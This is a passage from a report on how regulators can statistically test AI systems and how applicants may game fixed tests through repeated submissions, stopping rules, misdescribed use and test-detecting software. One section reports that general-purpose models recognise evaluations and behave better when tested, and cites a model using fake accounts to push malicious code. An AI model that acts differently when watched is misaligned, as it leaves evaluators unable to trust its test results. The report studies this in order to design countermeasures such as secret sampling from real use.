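Test results also depend on the mix of patients. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version without local adjustment at three Boston-area hospitals, using the cut-off of 25 that Epic suggests for a first evaluation. The model caught 67% of sepsis cases in patients over 69 but only 35% in those under 34. The younger group had just 54 cases, so the true figure could be from 23% to 49%, still well below the result for older patients. The model also wrongly flagged 32% of the oldest patients without sepsis, compared with under 1% of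 the youngest. A hospital with an older population would therefore catch more cases and get many more false alerts from the same software.

### When test cases resemble one another

The sepsis model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so testers have to decide what counts as one case. When Tuttle and colleagues counted each hospital stay once, the AUC was 0.86 and about one alert in seven was correct. When they judged the predictions hour by hour, which is closer to what a nurse experiences, the AUC fell to 0.62 and one alert in 25 was correct. Counting by stay makes the model look more accurate because it uses the highest score from the hours before sepsis began and ignores earlier false alerts in the same patient.

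Scores from one patient are also related to each other, which breaks the assumption of independent cases behind the confidence bound. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

Here $m$ is the number of cases in each group, such as the images from one patient or the prescriptions from one doctor. The correlation $\rho$ is 0 if cases in a group are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

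Suppose the 2,000 prescriptions in the pharmacy test come from 100 doctors, 20 from each, and $\rho$ is 0.1 because the program makes more errors on some doctors' handwriting. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the test provides only as much information as about 690 independent prescriptions. With the same measured failure rate of 0.6%, the upper confidence bound rises from 0.97% to about 1.35%, and the program no longer passes.

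The company needs more doctors. More prescriptions from the same doctors could never raise the effective sample above 100/0.1, or 1,000, and the bound would still be about 1.2%. With 290 doctors supplying 20 prescriptions each, the effective sample would be 2,000 again.

Related cases add the least evidence when they always succeed or fail together. A melanoma detector that gets all 299 test images right appears to meet a 1% limit on its failure rate. But if the images come from 30 patients and all the images of a patient give the same result, the test has only 30 independent cases, and the failure rate could be as high as 9.5%. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that developers with several images per patient may do better to divide their data by patient, but warn that this makes it harder to balance image features such as the kind of camera.

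### Error bars for general-purpose models

Developers usually test language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions. Some of these questions are often related, such as several about one passage or translations of the same item. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for analysing such tests, cites a 2024 paper by Miller that found standard errors can be more than three times the usual ones when they correctly account for related questions. If the standard error triples, 900 answers provide about as much information as 100 independent ones. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's methods from comparing two models to comparing many.

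Testers also have to decide what the score is meant to measure. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 NIST report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all similar questions.

For example, suppose a model always gets 80 of 100 questions right and always gets the other 20 wrong. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, with no uncertainty. Its generalized accuracy could be from 71% to 87%, because a different 100 questions might have been easier or harder. Regulators need to know the generalized accuracy when deciding on approval, since users will ask new questions.

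Keller and colleagues compared methods on 22 language models and three benchmarks. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes their work, explains that the usual formula for error bars is valid for generalized accuracy (on a wider set of questions) but makes them too wide for benchmark accuracy (on the fixed questions). Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The report also demonstrates a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty and each AI system's ability. This gives narrower error bars but relies on more assumptions.

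Many testers run each question several times because a language model may answer differently each time. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured how much this helps. They gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems, with two versions of the instructions and five runs of each. For $N$ problems and $R$ runs per problem, the variance of the score is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\mu_w}{R}\right)$$

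The first term, $\sigma_b^2$, measures how much a model's success rate varies between problems, and $\mu_w$ measures how much its results vary between runs on the same problem. Running each problem more times reduces only the second term, while adding more problems reduces both.

In this test the second term was small, because the models got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% at most. Treating the 495 runs of one model as independent would have been a serious mistake. The median correlation between runs was 0.744, so the design effect was nearly 4, and the 495 runs carried about as much information as 124 independent ones. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking were too close to separate.

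Zhou and colleagues recommend running each problem two or three times and using the rest of the budget for new problems. They used a setting that makes answers fairly predictable, and repetition would probably help more at settings that allow more variety.

None of these corrections makes the benchmark resemble real use. Generalized accuracy covers questions like those in the test, and benchmark writers rarely draw their questions at random from what users ask. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this about their own problems, which were the newest on a practice website. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from ten governments in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends that evaluators imitate the conditions of use as far as is practical and weigh the number of questions and repetitions against the cost. It also notes that the EU's code of practice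 for general-purpose models requires evaluations to demonstrate external validity. But it does not cover how to interpret the results, which a regulator would need to know to set a pass mark.

### What a guarantee for a small group costs

A good average can hide a high failure rate for a small group. Suppose 1% of prescriptions are for babies, and a program gets 20% of these wrong but only 0.3% of the others. Its overall failure rate is about 0.5%, so it would pass the 2,000-case test 79% of the time.

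A larger test of the same kind is more likely to approve a system that often fails for a small group, because it measures the low average failure rate more precisely. In deVadoss's example, the limit is 5%, and the system has a failure rate of 15% for a group that makes up 1% of cases and 2% for everyone else. A test of 400 cases approves this system 85% of the time, and a test of 1,600 almost always does.

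To show with 95% confidence that the program fails on fewer than 1% of babies' prescriptions, the company must test 299 of them without a failure. If it draws prescriptions at random from all patients, it will need about 29,900 on average to find that many. A sample of that size has roughly an even chance of containing too few, so the company would have to draw about 32,800 to be 95% sure of getting 299. The 2,000-case test is fairer to good programs, but using it for babies alone would take about 200,000 random prescriptions.

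deVadoss concludes that a guarantee for a group of this size costs 100 times as much as the group's own test. That is true only if testers can't pick out the group in advance. Pharmacies record dates of birth, so the company could draw 299 babies' prescriptions directly, test a separate sample from everyone else, and weight the two results to get the overall rate. This is much harder for disability or ethnic origin, which records often omit and data protection law restricts.

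A statistical model can also reduce the testing needed by using results from other groups to improve the estimate for a small one. But this assumes that the groups are somewhat alike, and a regulator worried about babies would want to check that assumption. Even if every group meets the limit, a claim that the program treats them equally needs its own equivalence test.

### When an update needs a new test

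A test result applies to the version tested. An update that helps a program read one style of handwriting may make it worse at reading another.

The AI Act requires a provider to repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", even if only the existing customer will use the changed system. Under Recital 128, this covers any change that "may affect the compliance" of the system, such as a new software architecture, and any change in its intended purpose. Almost any retraining could affect compliance, but the Act exempts changes planned at the first assessment. Under internal control, where the provider carries out its own assessment, the provider also decides whether an update falls within the rule.

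The United States has a similar exemption for medical devices. Since the end of 2022, the law has let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each new version and what could go wrong. Once the plan is approved, the maker needs no new application to release versions that follow it. A plan for the prescription reader might allow retraining every three months, provided each version fails on no more than 12 of 2,000 new, randomly chosen prescriptions.

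The American scheme is safer in one important respect, because the regulator checks the plan before sale. An EU provider that uses internal control approves its own plan, and could write one with a weak test or no test at all. A notified body that assesses the system could insist on a pass mark for future versions.

Small updates don't always need a full test. The new version can fail only where the old one failed or where the two give different answers, so its failure rate can't exceed the old rate plus the share of cases on which they differ. Suppose the old version failed on 8 of 2,000 prescriptions, which gives an upper bound of 0.72% on its failure rate. The company then runs both versions on 20,000 new prescriptions, without asking pharmacists to check the answers, and gets different doses for 20 of them. This gives an upper bound of 0.15% on the share that differs. Adding the two bounds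 puts the new version's failure rate below 0.87%, with at least 90% confidence.

The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, proposes a related comparison for deciding when a modified general-purpose model counts as a new one. It would compare the original and modified models' abilities or their answers to individual questions, or use indirect measures of how much the developer changed.

Frequent updates also give bad versions more chances to pass. If a company tests 12 versions in a year and each fails on exactly 1% of uses, a test with a 5% false approval rate has a 46% chance of passing at least one. deVadoss simulated 24 rounds of testing in which 30% of versions were exactly at the limit, and compared three ways of setting the false approval rate:

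| Rule | Acceptable versions that pass | Chance of at least one false approval |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the rate at every new test | 21% | 1% |
| Use 5% every time | 94% | 23% |
| Let the permitted rate grow after each approval and shrink after each refusal | 92% | 34% |

The first rule soon makes approval almost impossible, since the permitted rate falls to 0.005% by the tenth test. The third limits the proportion of approvals that are false, a measure deVadoss considers arguably more relevant to a regulator. In this simulation, using 5% for every test did slightly better even by that measure, but it doesn't guarantee such a limit in general.

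### Approvals with a scope and an expiry date

deVadoss would write these limits into the approval itself. It would name the exact version, the mix of uses it covers, the limit on failures and the confidence level. It would also state how many uses it is valid for and what people should do when it lapses. A change to the model, its instructions or its tools would end the approval at once. American aviation law has something similar, because an aircraft's airworthiness certificate stays valid only while its owner maintains the aircraft according to the rules.

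deVadoss contrasts this with the AI Act, which in the paper's account has "no expiry". That is right for systems under internal control, but Article 44 of the Act as adopted in 2024 limits notified bodies' certificates to five years for Annex I products and four years for Annex III uses. Either period is long for software that may change every month.

An approval can go out of date even if the software stays the same. Doctors may start using a new form, or the program may confuse a new drug's name with an old one. Monitoring can catch some of these problems. In another of deVadoss's simulations, a system's failure rate rose from 2% to 20%, and the monitor raised an alarm after 55 more cases on average. When the rate rose only to 8%, it raised an alarm within the next 1,000 cases less than half the time. A fresh test at a fixed date would catch many of the declines that monitoring misses.

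The obvious objection is the cost. At 30 seconds a prescription, a pharmacist needs about 17 hours to check a 2,000-case test. Testing a new version every month takes 200 hours a year, and doing so separately in all 27 EU countries takes 5,400 hours, the work of about three full-time pharmacists. A large company could afford that, but a small one might decide not to sell in the smaller countries. A full test of every update would be infeasible for a product like the eye-screening system, whose trial enrolled 900 patients, and companies might delay useful improvements as a result.

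Letting an approval lapse also has drawbacks, because staff have to go back to entering doses by hand. deVadoss points out that regulators who count only the software's failures will always see withdrawal as an improvement, even when the replacement does more harm than it prevents. An expiry rule could reduce this problem by requiring the new test several months before the old approval ends.

Regulators could also ask for a smaller test when a product that has passed a full one moves to a new place. Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital check the sepsis model on its own patients. If the prescription reader had no failures on 59 random local prescriptions, which would take half an hour to check, regulators could be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 5% there. This test would usually reveal a serious mismatch with local handwriting, but a program whose failure rate had risen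 to 2% would still pass 30% of the time. A single failure would be a reason to run the full test rather than reject the program, since even a program that fails on only 0.5% of uses has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 59.

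## Whether applicants can game a fixed test

A company that takes a test with a 5% false approval rate once has at most a 5% chance of passing by luck, but repeated attempts raise that chance. Suppose a program that reads prescriptions fails on exactly 1% of uses, the legal limit, and its maker resubmits it after every refusal. Even if every test uses fresh prescriptions, the program has a 64% chance of passing within 20 tests, since $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$.

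If a program is clearly over the limit, repeated attempts are much more likely to produce a pass on a small test than on a large one. A program that fails on 1.2% of prescriptions has a 42% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts at the 299-case test, which allows no failures. With the 2,000-case test, which allows 12, the chance is about 10%.

A company that runs its own test can gain a similar advantage by choosing when to stop. Used alone, each of these three plans keeps the false approval rate below 5%: no failures in 299 cases, at most one in 473, or at most two in 628. Suppose the company tests 299 cases, continues to 473 if it hasn't passed, and then to 628 if it still hasn't. A program whose failure rate is at the limit would then pass about 9% of the time. Under the AI Act's internal control procedure, no outsider checks before sale whether the provider did this.

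### Budgets for false approvals

A regulator can limit the total risk from repeated attempts by giving each product an error budget. Under the strictest scheme that deVadoss analyses, the permitted false approval rate is 2.5% at the first attempt and halves at each later one. However often the company tries, these rates add up to less than 5%, so the chance of ever approving an unacceptable version also stays below 5%.

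In deVadoss's simulation, this rule soon refused almost every good system, but every test had only 400 cases. A company that could pay for larger tests would have fewer good systems refused. With a 1% limit and no failures allowed, each halving adds only about 69 cases, so the tenth attempt needs 988. A program that fails on 0.5% of prescriptions would need about 2,600 cases at the first attempt and roughly 8,000 at the tenth to have an 80% chance of passing.

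Under alpha-investing, each approval adds to a company's error budget and raises the false approval rate permitted on later tests. Suppose a company starts with a budget of five points and takes a test with a 2.5% false approval rate. If its product fails, the company loses slightly more than 2.5 points and has to take stricter tests from then on. If the product passes, the company gains five points.

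A company could exploit this by submitting easy products first. Ten approvals in a row would bring its budget to 55 points, and the formula would let it use them all on a single test with a 35% false approval rate. The simulation doesn't include a company that does this deliberately. A regulator could prevent it by capping the rate for any one test at 5%.

Companies might also present one product as several, each with its own budget. deVadoss would therefore set one budget for the whole company and let it divide that budget among its products. That works only if the regulator knows which company is behind each application. All of deVadoss's figures come from simulations with no real AI system.

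### When a bad product is worth submitting

Whether a company keeps trying depends on what an attempt costs and what approval is worth. *An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016) showed that a regulator can keep bad products out by setting the false approval rate at the cost of the trial divided by the company's profit from approval. At a higher rate, a company can expect to make money by submitting a product it knows is bad.

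Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, give an example in which a drug trial costs $10 million and a useless drug has a 5% chance of passing. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that tests a useless drug earns $5 million on average, which is $5 million less than the trial costs. If approval is worth $1 billion, the company gains $40 million on average after paying for the trial. Suppose there are 20 useless drugs for every one that works, and the trial has 80% power. If every company applies, 56% of the approved drugs will be useless. If fewer than 1% of useless drugs passed, testing them would lose money on average, even with approval worth $1 billion.

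Testing software usually costs much less than a drug trial, so by the same reasoning, very low rates may be needed. Suppose collecting and checking one prescription costs $10, and approval is worth $2 million. The table shows what a company can expect if its program fails on 1.2% of prescriptions.

| | 299 cases, no failures allowed | 2,000 cases, up to 12 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one attempt | $3,000 | $20,000 |
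| Chance of passing | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| Expected earnings from one attempt | $54,000 | $10,000 |
| Average spending before it passes | $110,000 | $4 million |

The company should keep taking the small test until its program passes, but the large one isn't worth taking even once.

A program exactly at the 1% limit has a 3.8% chance of passing the large test. That chance is worth $76,000, so the company would still submit the program. The regulator could remove the profit by charging a $56,000 fee, or by requiring a deposit of about $58,000 that the company loses if its program fails. The deposit is easier on good applicants. A program that fails on 0.5% of prescriptions fails the test about 21% of the time, so its maker would lose about $12,000 on average. But some small companies might not be able to raise the money for a deposit.

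A company's decision to pay for a trial also tells the regulator something. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2023), in *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science*, assume that a company runs a trial only if it expects to profit. If the trial costs $C$ and approval is worth $R$, the company must think its chance of approval is at least $C/R$. The chance that its product is bad and passes anyway is at most the false approval rate, $\tau$. Therefore

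$$P(\text{bad} \mid \text{approved}) \leq \frac{\tau}{C/R}$$

They suggest setting $\tau$ at a quarter of $C/R$, so that at most 25% of approved drugs are useless. For the prescription reader, with a $20,000 test and a $2 million profit, this gives a false approval rate of 0.25%. The regulator doesn't have to guess how many applicants are bad, as it does with the decision theorists' method, but the rule relies on companies judging their own products correctly, or at least not losing money as a group.

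The rule is only as good as the estimates of cost and profit:

- Tetenov calculates a rate of about 15% for an average final-stage drug trial.
- Bates and colleagues assume a cost of $50 million and profits of $1 billion to $100 billion, which imply rates from 5% down to 0.05%.
- *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) assumes a cost of $200 million and an average profit of at most $800 million from a useless drug, which implies 25%.

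Whether a company gains by submitting a bad product depends largely on how long the product can keep earning money. Bates and colleagues acknowledge that lawsuits, reputational damage and insurers' refusal to pay also deter bad applications, so the true share of useless drugs may be lower than their formula implies.

The argument also exposes a weakness in the lenient false-positive rates that Montazerhodjat and Lo calculated for deadly diseases. At their 27.9% rate for pancreatic cancer, a company that spent $50 million to test a placebo and stood to earn $1 billion would gain $229 million on average. Bates and colleagues point out that the cost-benefit analysis behind such rates doesn't account for how companies would respond. A regulator could calculate one limit from the harm from wrong decisions and another from the company's incentives, and use the lower one.

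Companies also choose the size of their trials with the standard in mind. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) shows that a looser standard can make a company less likely to pass, depending on how its costs and expected revenue change with the size of the trial. So a regulator that lets applicants choose the trial size can't assume that a looser standard will help good products.

*A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, by Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, extends the argument to companies that test several claims at once. The regulator should make each test stricter if additional claims cost nothing to test, but doesn't need to if the cost rises in proportion to the number of claims. For example, a company could test ten claims about its program on the same 2,000 prescriptions for little more than the cost of testing one claim, so the regulator should make each test stricter.

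### How often drug companies seem to cheat

Companies can also improve their results by p-hacking, or trying different analyses until one is statistically significant. In *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results across phases* (2020), the economists Jérôme Adda, Christian Decker and Marco Ottaviani looked for signs of this in a public American registry of drug trials. If p-hacking were common, many results would just pass the 5% threshold for significance.

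They found no such cluster overall, but in final-stage trials by small companies, results that just reached significance were noticeably more common than results that just missed it. Final-stage trials also produced significant results more often than earlier ones. For large companies, almost all of this difference arose because the companies stopped developing drugs with poor early results, which is what a regulator would want, but part of the difference remained unexplained for small companies.

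This is fairly reassuring about drug trials, but regulators supervise those closely and the companies had to publish their results. A provider that assesses its own AI system under internal control has much more freedom to leave out a failed test.

Michaillat and McCloskey, in *Incentive-Compatible Critical Values*, propose thresholds strict enough to compensate for p-hacking. For example, if a regulator suspected companies of running up to 20 tests and reporting the best one, it could keep the overall false approval rate at 5% by requiring 594 cases without a failure instead of 299. But an honest company that ran only one test would be less likely to pass. If its program failed on 0.1% of prescriptions, it would pass 55% of the time instead of 74%.

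### Describing an easier job

A company can also pass by misdescribing the application domain. Suppose 70% of prescriptions are typed, and a program gets 0.2% of these wrong but 3.5% of the handwritten ones. Its failure rate is 1.19%, so it has less than a 1% chance of passing the 2,000-case test. If the company claims that 90% are typed and the testers choose their sample accordingly, the failure rate in the test falls to about 0.53% and the chance of passing rises to 73%.

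deVadoss would have regulators compare the claim with records of actual use, such as the logs of cloud platforms and app stores, and charge a penalty that grows with the square of the error. Here the claimed shares of typed and handwritten prescriptions are each wrong by 0.2, and the squares add up to 0.08. The regulator multiplies this by a penalty weight. If the weight is ten times the value of approval, the lie costs 0.8 times that value, slightly more than the company can expect to gain. With a weight of five, it would still be worth lying.

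Small exaggerations can leave an applicant better off however heavily the penalty is weighted, because halving an exaggeration cuts the penalty to a quarter but the benefit only to about half. This hardly mattered in deVadoss's simulation of 500 imaginary products. The unacceptable products passed 46% of the time without a penalty. With a penalty weight of ten, they passed 0.2% of the time, about as often as when applicants described them honestly.

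As written, though, the formula also charges honest companies, because it compares the claimed shares with one use at a time. In the prescription example, a company that correctly reported 70% would owe 4.2 times the value of approval, so nobody would apply. The regulator could fix this by subtracting the charge for an accurate description.

### Products that recognise a test

From 2009 to 2015, Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars worldwide with software that detected official emissions tests. The software used signs such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car runs on rollers in a laboratory. The pollution controls worked fully during a test, but on the road some cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides.

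Testing more cars in the laboratory wouldn't have exposed Volkswagen's fraud, because 3,000 cars would have behaved the same way there as three. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess emissions by driving three cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. The two Volkswagens among them emitted up to 35 times the limit. The scandal eventually cost the company more than €30 billion, but a penalty of any size deters a company only if it expects to be caught.

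A system can benefit even if it recognises only some of the test cases. In deVadoss's example, the limit is 5% and the system makes 60% fewer mistakes when it recognises a test case. The table shows its chance of passing a 400-case test.

| Test cases the system recognises | If it fails on 6% of real uses | If it fails on 8% of real uses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | Under 0.1% |
| Half | 9% | 0.5% |
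| Three-quarters | 33% | 6% |
| All | 74% | 37% |

General-purpose AI models can sometimes recognise a test without being programmed to. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reported in October that newer models behaved better in replays of a cybersecurity test but more often said that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic, which makes the models, disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

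The size of the effect is also unclear. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that in 43% of test transcripts from a later model, Anthropic's investigation linked a choice the model made to its awareness of being tested. The figure was 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

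A good result is less convincing if the model recognised the test, but a bad result still counts against it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. More realistic tests may help. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a test setup whose records the tested models could not reliably tell apart from those of real use.

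### Secret samples

The simplest way to stop companies from preparing for particular test cases is to keep the cases secret, but careless reuse can reveal them. Suppose a program fails on 20 of an authority's 2,000 secret prescriptions, and the authority returns those 20 to show the company what went wrong. The company could correct only these mistakes and pass the same test without a failure, while its program remained almost as bad on all other prescriptions. The authority should therefore report only the kinds of error it found, or replace the set after every attempt.

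Secret cases don't help if the product can recognise that it is in a test at all. deVadoss proposes drawing the cases from real use instead:

1. Before a period of use begins, an independent assessor randomly decides which uses to check, for example 2,000 of the next 100,000 prescriptions.
2. The assessor publishes an encrypted version of the list. It works like a sealed envelope, because nobody can read the list and the assessor can't change it later.
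3. After the program has processed the prescriptions, experts check the chosen ones.
4. The assessor reveals the list, so that others can confirm that nobody altered it.

The program can't do better on the chosen prescriptions than on the rest, because nothing marks them as chosen when it reads them. In deVadoss's example, a system that fails on 6% of uses would pass such a check only 0.2% of the time, however good it was at recognising tests.

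A product isn't used in practice before approval, so a regulator would need a trial period. A program that reads prescriptions could work alongside pharmacists for a month, with only the pharmacists' entries being used. But a company could write software that behaves well for that month and worse afterwards, so the secret checks would have to continue after approval.

deVadoss leaves two problems unsolved. If the company controls the experts who check the answers, it can corrupt the result however well the assessor hid the sample. The system may also change its own conditions of use. If the program struggles with handwriting, for example, pharmacies may persuade doctors to type. The company's description of the domain would then become wrong, and it could face a penalty for a change it never planned.

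### Registered plans and independent testers

A public register of test plans would make repeated attempts visible. Before anyone draws the sample, the company would have to record the version of the program, the application domain, the number of cases and the number of failures allowed. If it never reported the result, the regulator could count the attempt as a failure.

Evidence from medicine suggests that fewer trials find a benefit when researchers must register their main outcome in advance. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. After 2000, when registration was required, only 2 of 25 did. Other things also changed, such as the quality of the treatments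 that new ones had to beat, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

Someone also has to compare the plan with the report. In a 2019 study, Ben Goldacre and colleagues did this for 67 trials in five leading medical journals. In 58 of the trials, the researchers had left out planned outcomes or added new ones without saying so.

Independent testers could make that comparison, but it matters who chooses and pays them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired their own pollution auditors, who regularly reported emissions just below the limit when the true figures were higher. In an experiment there, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory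 met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

Providers of biometric systems that need an outside assessment under the AI Act can usually choose their own notified body, much as the factories in Gujarat chose their auditors. Regulators could instead assign the assessor at random and pay it from a pool of fees collected from all applicants. They could also use deVadoss's secret samples to check the assessor's work. If an assessor estimated a failure rate of 0.5% and the system then failed on 1.5% of a large sample from real use, the regulator could investigate whether the assessor had been careless or the system had changed.
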